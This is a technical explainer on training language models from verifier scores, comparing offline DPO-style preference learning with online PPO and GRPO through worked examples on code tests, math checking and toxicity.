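# Offline preference learning and online reinforcement learning when the feedback is a score from a verifier

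## Scores, preference pairs and the two ways of training on them

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then on example answers to instructions, and finally on judgements of answers that it, or a similar model, has written. These judgements come in two common forms. In one, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which gives a preference pair. In the other, a program called a verifier gives a single answer a number, called a scalar reward. For example, a test suite returns 1 for working code, or a classifier returns the probability that a comment is toxic.

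Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method for training on stored judgements, needs pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. A verifier such as a test suite gives each answer a score instead, so a developer who wants to use DPO must first turn the scores into pairs. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which can use the scores directly but draws new answers from the model throughout training, which takes more computing and engineering work. Switching from one method to the other changes both the form of the judgement and the source of the answers, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one change to the other.

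### What verifiers return

Code is the clearest case. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, start from a programming problem x with K unit tests, each of which runs a candidate program y and returns 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Two rewards follow. The test fraction is the number of tests passed divided by K. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0.9 under the first and nothing under the second. (Li and colleagues call the test fraction a "pass rate". The pass rate of a model on a problem is a different quantity, the share of its attempts that the verifier accepts.)

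For mathematics, the verifier compares the model's final answer with a known one, and it must recognize that 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a study from Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the open toolkit Math-Verify to give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They excluded problems that ask for a proof, which answer matching cannot check, and multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick the right option without any useful reasoning.

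Toxicity classifiers return a continuous score. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores related attributes such as insult and threat. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9 out of 1.0. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Open classifiers can replace it in training, with the scale reversed so that less toxic text gets a higher score.

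The number of values a score can take affects how often scores tie. A binary reward can take only two values, so ties are common. The fraction of K tests passed can take K + 1 values. Two toxicity probabilities are almost never exactly equal.

### The objective

DPO and the standard reinforcement learning methods start from the same objective. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model being trained, the policy, gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. With r(x, y) for the reward, training looks for the policy that solves

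$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big(r(x,y)\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The objective is the average reward for the policy's responses to the prompts, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Beta sets the strength of the penalty.

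*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using a KL penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The first reason is weaker for unit tests, which run just as well on unusual programs as on ordinary ones, and Li and colleagues train with no KL penalty. *RL-IF* (2026), where the reward comes from a hate-speech classifier, keeps a fixed KL penalty.

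A small example makes the trade-off concrete. Take one coding problem that the reference model solves in 25% of its attempts, with reward 1 for passing all the tests, 0 otherwise, and beta set to 0.5. A policy identical to the reference model has an expected reward of 0.25 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.25. Now suppose training raises the pass rate to p and leaves the relative probabilities among passing programs, and among failing ones, as they were. The divergence is then

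$$\mathrm{KL} = p\,\ln\frac{p}{0.25} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{0.75}$$

At p = 0.5 the divergence is 0.144, and the objective is 0.5 − 0.072 = 0.43. At p = 1 the divergence is ln 4, about 1.386, and the objective falls to 0.31. With this beta, a policy that always solves the problem has a lower objective than one that solves it half the time. The best policy solves it more than half the time but not always. A closed formula gives this policy up to a per-prompt constant (the partition function) that is hard to compute for a real language model.

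A beta of 0.5 is relatively high. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) tried values from 0.05 to 0.5 when training against toxicity, and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gives the useful range as 0.1 and below. At 0.1, the policy that always solves the problem would reach 0.86 and easily beat the other two.

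### Pairs: the Bradley-Terry model and DPO

Researchers began training language models on preference pairs because people can compare outputs more easily than they can grade them. Amini and colleagues point out that the absolute quality of a summary depends on its coherence, faithfulness and brevity together, and raters struggle to put one number on that. Choosing the better of two summaries is simpler. But the objective above requires a numerical reward, so we need a way to relate comparisons to rewards.

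The usual connection is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward and that a judge prefers the first response to the second with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\,|\,x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap counts, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing.

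In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons with this formula and then run reinforcement learning against the fitted model. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both steps. They showed that the reward can be rewritten, apart from a constant for each prompt, as beta times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where π is the policy that is optimal for that reward. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels, because it is the same for both responses. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

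$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other, and the average runs over a stored set of pairs. Each training step needs four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model, and updates the policy by ordinary gradient descent. There is no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training.

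In the coding example, one passing and one failing program form a pair. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If some updates later the policy has doubled the probability of the passing program and halved that of the failing one, the expression inside σ is 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69, the model's implied probability of the right preference is two thirds, and the loss is 0.41. The gradient's weight is the probability that the policy implies for the wrong ordering, which has dropped from a half to a third. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the policy has in the wrong order. The loss would be the same if the passing program had halved in probability and the failing one had fallen to an eighth, since the ratio between the two changes is four in both cases. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter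 of his textbook on RLHF, that DPO often lowers both probabilities.

DPO became popular in large part because it is simple. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and the Tülu models among those trained with DPO or a variant of it.

### Samples: PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) use the numeric reward directly and improve the policy in a loop. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the verifier scores them. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the expected reward for that prompt. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, and the loop repeats with the updated policy. Matrenok and colleagues describe PPO as subtracting the KL penalty from the reward and GRPO as adding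 it to the loss as a separate term.

PPO gets its expected reward from a second network, often as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards. It can also take several gradient steps on one batch, and it normally clips the update so that no response's probability moves too far from its value when the response was sampled. The toxicity run in *RL-IF*, a small experiment, lasted 300 rounds, each with 32 gradient steps on 64 continuations, and had clipping switched off.

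GRPO drops the second network. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. The standard form then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four programs for the coding problem and the tests score them 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the standard deviation of N binary rewards with mean μ as the square root of μ(1 − μ), which is 0.433 here. The passing program gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing program gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

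Published versions differ on the denominator. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, with N − 1 instead of N, which makes the advantages +1.5 and −0.5. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) omits the division, arguing that it biases the optimisation, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25. Lanchantin and colleagues also write the advantage as reward minus mean. The ratio is three to one in each case, so within a single group the choice affects only the step size. Across problems, it affects how much a rare success counts. For one correct answer in a group of eight, dividing makes the advantage about three times as large.

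If all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal in any version. On the coding problem, four attempts all fail with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%, so almost a third of groups of four are wasted at the start of training.

### Turning scores into pairs

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to learn from people's comparisons, and its loss does not use scores. Amini and colleagues note that where a reward function already exists, the preference data has to be constructed from it. They follow the original DPO experiments on steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, sampling several responses to each prompt from the starting model and scoring each one. In every pair of responses to a prompt, they store the higher-scoring response as preferred and the other as dispreferred, dropping pairs with equal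 scores.

Pairs can be selected in different ways. For mathematics, where their checker is binary, Lanchantin and colleagues pick one correct and one incorrect response at random. For open-ended requests, they use a reward model that returns a scalar and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) pairs a passing program with a failing one from the same pool of candidates.

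Like GRPO, the recipe gives no training signal on prompts where every response gets the same score. Two attempts at the coding problem give one pass and one failure only 37.5% of the time, while four attempts give at least one usable pair 68% of the time. When the four scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, random picking keeps one pair and discards two of the failures, whereas GRPO would use all four programs. The pair also doesn't record whether its scores were 1 and 0 or 0.9 and 0.8.

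### Pair or score, stored or fresh

The recipe fixes the form of the data but doesn't specify when to sample the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the options with one number, s, which is the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Offline training never refreshes this model, so s is infinite and every response is generated before training begins. Online training has s = 1, so each update uses responses from the current policy. Anything in between is semi-online, and they tried 5, 10 and 100. The usual labels are looser. Most people would call the PPO run in *RL-IF* online, even though it takes 32 gradient steps per batch and most of its updates therefore use slightly stale responses. Li and colleagues use each batch for a single update, so their training is online in the strict sense.

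The DPO loss does not depend on where its two responses came from. A developer can sample from the current policy, score the samples, form pairs and take a DPO step, over and over, and Lambert lists several published variants that work in this way. So DPO need not be offline, and there are two questions to answer about any method, with four combinations:

| | Stored responses (offline) | Fresh samples (semi-online or online) |
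|---|---|---|
| **Preference pairs** | DPO as Rafailov and colleagues designed it | DPO on newly sampled and scored pairs |
| **Scalar rewards** | QRPO | PPO, GRPO |

The lower left cell long had the fewest methods. Matrenok and colleagues, who draw up a similar table, attribute this to the partition function, which cancels when a loss compares two responses but not when it uses one response and its score. Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), transforms the reward so that the partition function can be computed, which lets it learn from a single stored response. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) fits the cell partly, because it takes unpaired responses but needs just a good or bad label for each, not a score. GRPO belongs in the bottom row even though it compares responses within a group, because the size of each reward affects the update.

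Offline DPO differs from PPO and GRPO on both dimensions of the table, since it trains on pairs instead of scores and on stored responses instead of new ones. Two toxicity experiments show why this makes results hard to interpret. Amini and colleagues and *RL-IF* both start from GPT-Neo 2.7B, use prompts with a toxicity above 0.3 from RealToxicityPrompts, and score the output with the same hate-speech classifier. But Amini and colleagues turn the scores into stored pairs, while *RL-IF* feeds them to PPO on new samples. If one of the resulting models were less toxic, the cause could equally be the information lost in pairing or a difference in coverage, the extent to which the training responses include those that a good policy would give. Lanchantin and colleagues avoid the problem by running DPO at several values of s alongside GRPO at s = 1, with the same starting model and verifier.

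## What a preference pair keeps of a score, and what it throws away

DPO needs pairs because of a single term in the formula for the optimal policy. The derivation is short. Fix a prompt x, and write the reward and the KL penalty as one average over the policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

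The denominator on the right is the reference probability of a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Over all possible responses these products do not usually sum to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Their sum is the partition function Z(x), and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

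The objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for π* from earlier work and built DPO on it.

In the coding example, the reference model solves the problem in 25% of its attempts and beta is 0.5, so the factor is e² = 7.39 for a passing program and 1 for a failing one. Z is 0.75 + 0.25 × 7.39 = 2.60. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every passing program by 7.39/2.60 = 2.84 and that of every failing program by 1/2.60 = 0.385, so it solves the problem about 71% of the time. Its objective value is 0.5 × ln 2.60 = 0.48, compared with 0.43 for the policy that succeeds half the time and 0.31 for the one that always succeeds.

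For a language model, Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Matrenok and colleagues point out that it is also the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's own responses, so it depends only on how the rewards are distributed. With a pass-or-fail verifier, Z(x) equals 1 − p + p·e^(1/β), where p is the pass rate, which a developer can estimate by sampling. Z(x) is much harder to estimate with continuous rewards, because a few rare high scores dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards and a beta of 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

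Without Z(x), a response and its score do not determine how far to move the response's probability. Take an easier problem that the reference model solves 90% of the time. There Z is 6.75, and the optimal policy multiplies each passing program's probability by only 1.09. The reward is 1 in both problems and beta is the same, but the right adjustment is 2.84 in one and 1.09 in the other. Two responses to the same prompt avoid the difficulty. Solve the formula for the reward, subtract, and Z(x) cancels:

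$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}$$

Replacing π* on the right-hand side with the policy being trained gives the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, which we call the margin. For a passing and a failing program, the optimal margin is 0.52 − (−0.48) = 1, the difference between their rewards. Responses to different prompts cannot be paired this way because each prompt has its own Z.

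The usual way around the problem is to cancel Z using pairs, but a loss can also work without them. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) proves that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as a sum of two simpler terms. The first weights each response's log-probability by a score, which is the share of comparisons the response wins minus one half. The second pulls the policy towards the reference model and uses no labels. If a tie counts as half a win, the scores in the coding example are +0.375 for a passing program and −0.125 for a failing one. These are exactly half of reward minus mean, which is the GRPO advantage before it is divided by the standard deviation. However, the label-free term requires an intractable sum over all responses, and computing it on the stored pairs alone gives ordinary DPO again.

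### Labels without noise

Rafailov and colleagues' proof that DPO reaches the optimal policy assumes a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model. With rewards of 1 and 0, such a judge mistakenly prefers the failing program 27% of the time. The rate of these mistakes determines how far DPO raises the passing program's probability relative to the failing one's. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. If the judge prefers the first response with probability γ, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio between the two responses by (γ/(1 − γ))^(1/β). For γ = 0.73 and β = 0.5, the factor is e², which matches the optimal policy.

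A test suite always scores a passing program above a failing one, so γ is 1 and the factor is infinite. The table shows how the coding example changes as the margin grows, again assuming that training doesn't change the relative probabilities among passing programs or among failing ones.

| Margin | Pass rate | Objective | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
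| 2 | 95% | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 0.31 | 0.007 |

The objective peaks at a margin of 1, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows beyond that. Beta still affects how far the policy must move to reach a given margin, and so how far it has moved when training stops, but it no longer sets an end point.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. One of their experiments has three possible responses, and the data contain each pair once, with consistent labels (a beats b, b beats c, a beats c). After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on a at every strength of regularisation they tried. They add that scarce human data can have the same defect. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent judgements will all favour it about half the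 time, and the dataset then looks deterministic. More human judgements would correct this, but rerunning unit tests would not, because the verdict stays the same.

If the tests are good, a policy that always passes them may be what a developer wants, and a smaller beta would make nearly the same policy optimal. But the table assumes that probability moves from failing programs to passing ones, and the DPO loss doesn't ensure this. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two stored programs, so it can keep falling while both become less likely. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that DPO's optimal solutions include policies that give almost no probability to any preferred response in the training data. In its simplified case, where the model is a set of word frequencies, training moves probability to texts made up only of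 the words that best separate the preferred response from the rejected one.

According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, perfectly consistent labels move the policy away from the reference model less in RLHF with a learned reward model than in DPO. Fitting a reward model to such labels would require infinite rewards, but in practice developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite and the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

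Their own remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that penalises deviation in either direction from a fixed log-ratio of 1/(2β). In the coding example that target is 1, which corresponds to a pass rate of 48%, and halving β would raise the pass rate to 71%. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places both losses in a wider family. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even on pairs that the model already orders correctly. The squared loss rises again past its target, and the hinge loss of SLiC, another offline method, becomes flat. The runaway margin therefore comes from combining noiseless labels with a logistic loss, and changing either one prevents it. However, IPO's target is the same for every pair, whatever the two scores were.

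### Soft labels

The other option is to keep the logistic loss and change the label. *C2-DPO* (2025) treats preference training as classification. DPO gives the winner a label of 1, and IPO in effect gives it σ(1/2), or 0.62. Cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, would also stop at a finite margin if the labels were soft. Conservative DPO (cDPO) is a loss of this kind:

$$-\hat p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-\hat p)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

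*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) explains that the gradient's weight is p̂ − σ(m), where p̂ is the soft label and m is the margin. Training therefore stops when the policy's implied preference matches the label. DPO's weight is 1 − σ(m), which never quite reaches zero.

A verifier's scores give the label directly, as p̂ = σ(r₁ − r₂). The loss is then lowest when the margin equals the score difference, as it does for the optimal policy. For a pair with one passing and one failing program, p̂ is 0.73, and the loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.58 at 1, 0.66 at 2 and 1.35 at 5. The minimum is now at the optimal policy, which solves the problem 71% of the time.

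The 0.73 encodes the size of a reward gap in a form the loss can use, not doubt about which program is better. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several sources of soft labels, including averaging a language-model judge's answers to the same repeated question. A deterministic test suite gives the same answer each time, so averaging its verdicts leaves the label at 1, and for labels of 1 the robust loss in that work reduces exactly to DPO. To get a soft label, the developer has to compute it from the scores. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) instead starts with a loss on scored responses and obtains DPO as the limit in which any difference in score, however small, counts as decisive.

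Soft labels have a practical weakness when scores lie between 0 and 1. The scores differ by at most 1, so every label lies between 0.5 and 0.73, and a toxicity difference of 0.1 gives a label of just 0.52. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports that cDPO does poorly when most labels are only moderately confident. Its toy example has 100 actions, with reward rising steadily from one end to the other and training data clustered around two points. The cDPO policy fitted the data accurately but kept its peak at the low-reward cluster, while the DPO policy moved to the high-reward one. However, the example fixes the KL penalty's strength, beta, at 1, which is strong enough to keep even the optimal policy close to the data. On this evidence, I think the strong penalty is more to blame than the soft labels, and the obvious next step is to lower beta.

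The alternative in that work, geometric averaging, multiplies the margin by 2p̂ − 1 inside the ordinary DPO loss. The multiplier is 0.46 for a pass against a fail and 0.05 for a toxicity gap of 0.1, so near-ties have little influence. But for any p̂ above one half, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The size of the score gap therefore affects how strongly training increases the margin, but the optimal margin is still infinite.

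### Size and level

The most obvious thing an ordinary preference pair loses is the size of the gap between the two scores. If two programs pass 100% and 90% of the tests on one problem, and 100% and 10% on another, the stored labels are identical. Yet with beta at 0.5, the optimal policy should shift the probability ratio in favour of the better program by a factor of e^0.2 = 1.22 in the first case and e^1.8 = 6.05 in the second. At the start of training, DPO gives both pairs the same weight. Amini and colleagues make this criticism with toxicity and code-execution scores in mind. Their variant of DPO and the regression method REBEL both put the score difference back into the loss.

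A less reliable judge would have preserved more information about the gap between the scores. A judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model would prefer the better program 52% of the time on the first problem and 71% on the second, and with many judgements you could estimate the gaps from those frequencies. A verifier that is always right ranks the better program first 100% of the time on both problems, so the rankings don't show which gap is larger. The verifier's scores do contain the gaps, but the developer discards them by reducing each pair of scores to a winner and a loser.

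Less obviously, a preference pair also discards the level of the scores. If one continuation has a toxicity of 0.9 and another 0.8, the second becomes the "preferred" response, although a developer would want neither. This loss may seem harmless, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

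The proof, however, covers all the responses to a prompt, and a dataset contains only a few. Suppose the reward is 1 minus toxicity, and the reference model writes a mild continuation (toxicity 0.2) 90% of the time and two toxic ones (0.8 and 0.9) 5% of the time each. With beta at 0.5, Z is 4.59, and the optimal policy cuts the toxic continuations to 32% and 27% of their original probabilities. If the dataset holds only the toxic pair, even a perfect soft label determines only the ratio of their probabilities, 1.22. A policy that writes the 0.8 continuation 50% of the time and the 0.9 one 41% of the time fits the label equally well. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example, with three possible responses and data on two, and show that infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss.

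Adding a pair that compares the mild continuation with one of the toxic ones would remove the ambiguity, since the three probabilities must sum to one. So a set of pairs can recover the level if its comparisons connect the bad responses to better ones. Pairing the best and worst of many samples helps, as long as at least one sample is good. When every sample is toxic, the developer can see this from the scores and drop the pair, which would be impossible with preferences alone.

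The same problem arises with high scores. Matrenok and colleagues note that both responses in a pair may be better than what the model currently writes, in which case the loss lowers the probability of a response worth learning from. For example, a program that passes 90% of the tests is rejected when paired with one that passes them all, even if the model's usual attempt passes 20%. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which would happen to be right for the two toxic continuations but wrong for the two programs.

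### When there is no pair to form

A single logged response with a score, such as one comment and its toxicity, gives DPO nothing to compare. If the developer can still run the model and the verifier, they can sample a second response and score it. This nearly always produces a usable pair for toxicity, but it works less well for unit tests on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a second attempt will tie with a logged failure 98% of the time. If the developer cannot score anything new, neither DPO nor QRPO can use the record, because QRPO ranks the stored score against the scores of new samples from the reference model. KTO can still use it once a threshold turns the score into a good or bad label.

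Ties are the other obstacle. If a model passes with probability p on each independent attempt, n attempts all pass with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that they yield at least one pair is what remains:

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

| Pass rate | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (or 98%) | 4% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% (or 95%) | 10% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
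| 25% (or 75%) | 38% | 68% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |

Problems the model has nearly mastered and problems it can barely solve produce the fewest pairs. Losing the barely solvable ones matters more, because the model has the most left to learn from them. More attempts help in every row, and an offline developer has to generate them only once.

The average pass rate makes ties look rarer than they are. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an average pass rate of 32.5% for the model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At that rate, the formula predicts ties in 56% of groups of two. They found ties in 90%, because the model failed every sampled attempt on 57.5% of the problems and passed every one on 22.5%. They prove that variation in pass rates between problems can only raise the share of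 ties above what the formula predicts from the average.

Scoring programs by the fraction of tests they pass would break many of these ties, but it would also create pairs in which a program that passes two tests out of ten is preferred to one that passes a single test. Such a pair keeps the order of the two scores but loses the fact that both programs failed most of the tests.

A tied pair contains some information. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a γ of one half means that the policy should keep the reference model's ratio between the two responses. Plain DPO cannot express this, so developers usually discard close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. To test the effect of keeping them, Chen and colleagues had a translation model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions made a clear pair, and the two closest in score made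 a near-tied one. Adding the near-tied pairs to DPO, with the slightly higher score marked as the winner, made translations worse at almost every distance from the reference model and kept the trained model closer to it. Two modified losses, which use older statistical models that give ties their own probability, could include the same pairs without making translations worse.

A tie-aware loss is a limited gain when the score comes from a verifier. Two failed programs count as a tie, as do two successful ones, and in either case the loss only trains the policy to hold the ratio steady. On a problem that the policy never solves, the loss can restrain the policy, but it doesn't train it to prefer a program outside the pair.

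### GRPO has the same problem with ties

This doesn't favor GRPO over DPO, because GRPO also learns nothing from a tied group. The same formula gives its chance of a usable group, with n as the group size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) ran GRPO on 6,000 simulated pass-or-fail prompts, and the formula closely matched the measured share of wasted groups (R² = 0.999). A large share of groups is also wasted in real training. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models with groups of eight. Only 46% and 53% of the groups had mixed results, and so were usable, on mathematics, and 37% and 43% on logic puzzles.

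One common response is dynamic sampling, which discards a tied group and draws another for the same prompt until the results are mixed or the attempts reach a cap. At a pass rate of 2% and with no cap, getting one usable group takes an average of almost seven groups of eight, or 54 programs. In Ellison and colleagues' runs, dynamic sampling raised the smaller model's accuracy on mathematics only from 37.7% to 38.5%. An offline developer who keeps sampling until a pair appears needs a similar number of programs.

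GRPO learns nothing from a tied group because it subtracts the group's average score, but reinforcement learning does not have to do that. Nie and colleagues replaced the advantage with a fixed +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a group of four failures lowers the probability of all four. They prove that, in expectation, this raises the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, provided the model has some chance to begin with. After 200 training steps on GSM8K with groups of four, the fixed version reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for the group-average version and 25.5% for the untrained model. With groups of eight the gap shrank to 85.8% against 81.7%, as one would expect if ties were the main cause. These results come mostly from one model on one easy benchmark, and the fixed version's accuracy with groups of four ranged from 65% to 90% between runs,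 so the size of the effect may not carry over. But they do show that a model can learn from a tied group when the training method uses the scores themselves, which a dataset of preference pairs does not record.

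## Mathematical reasons for training on fresh samples

Even a loss that used every score exactly would train only on the responses in its dataset. Training also changes the probabilities of all other responses, because the probabilities must sum to one and a single network produces them all. Several theorems describe what can go wrong with those other responses, and most of them support drawing fresh samples. But the theorems make different assumptions, and some of those assumptions change when the reward comes from a verifier instead of a model trained on preferences.

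### A response outside the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compare two sets of policies for the same preference dataset. The DPO set contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss. The PPO set contains every policy that results from fitting a reward model to the data and then exactly maximising the KL-regularised reward. According to their Theorem 4.1, the PPO set is a proper subset of the DPO set.

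That it lies inside follows from the derivation of DPO. Every policy implies a reward, β log(π/π_ref), and its DPO loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss of that reward. A policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model therefore minimises the DPO loss too. To show that the DPO set has extra members, they use three responses and a single stored pair, in which y₁ beats y₂:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
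| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b is zero, however small a is, so a policy can minimise it while writing y₃ 90% of the time. PPO cannot reach this policy, because the optimal policy for its objective multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and the reference probability of y₃ is zero.

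The separation depends entirely on the reference model giving y₃ a probability of zero. Suppose it instead writes y₃ once in a million attempts. The stored pair contains no information about y₃, so a reward model that fits the pair perfectly may still give y₃ a very high reward, and PPO would then move probability to it. More generally, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is optimal for its own implied reward, and that reward fits the data as well as any other. So if every response has some reference probability, DPO and PPO have the same set of possible solutions (allowing the infinite rewards that the example already needs to push y₂ to zero). Language models give every text a probability above zero, so the theorem does not strictly separate DPO from PPO for language models.

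A small experiment by Xu and colleagues shows the same problem when the starting probability is not zero. They trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. For one response that was missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model made similar mistakes, but PPO's KL penalty limited their effect. The group's larger experiments, on safety and code, also favour PPO.

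A verifier makes the argument stronger. Suppose y₁ passes the tests, y₂ fails them and y₃ is an empty file. The tests give y₃ a reward of 0, so the reinforcement learning objective has one optimal policy, which almost never writes y₃ if the reference model almost never does. The DPO loss on the stored pair (y₁, y₂) still allows a policy that writes y₃ 90% of the time.

### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the stored responses come from the reference model π_ref. They consider how large the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) can get, rather than only whether π_ref gives zero probability to a response that π can produce. If the ratio never exceeds C, an error that averages 0.01 on the stored responses averages at most 0.01 × C on the responses of π.

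DPO and IPO provably need one finite bound C that holds for every possible policy. One such policy always writes the same arbitrary text, so the reference model must give every text a probability of at least 1/C. C is then at least the number of possible texts, which is about 10⁴⁷⁰ for responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A real model formally meets this condition, but the guaranteed limit on DPO's shortfall grows in proportion to C, so it is useless at this size. RLHF needs the bound only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest reward the reward model can give. The C for this smaller group is never larger and may be far smaller.

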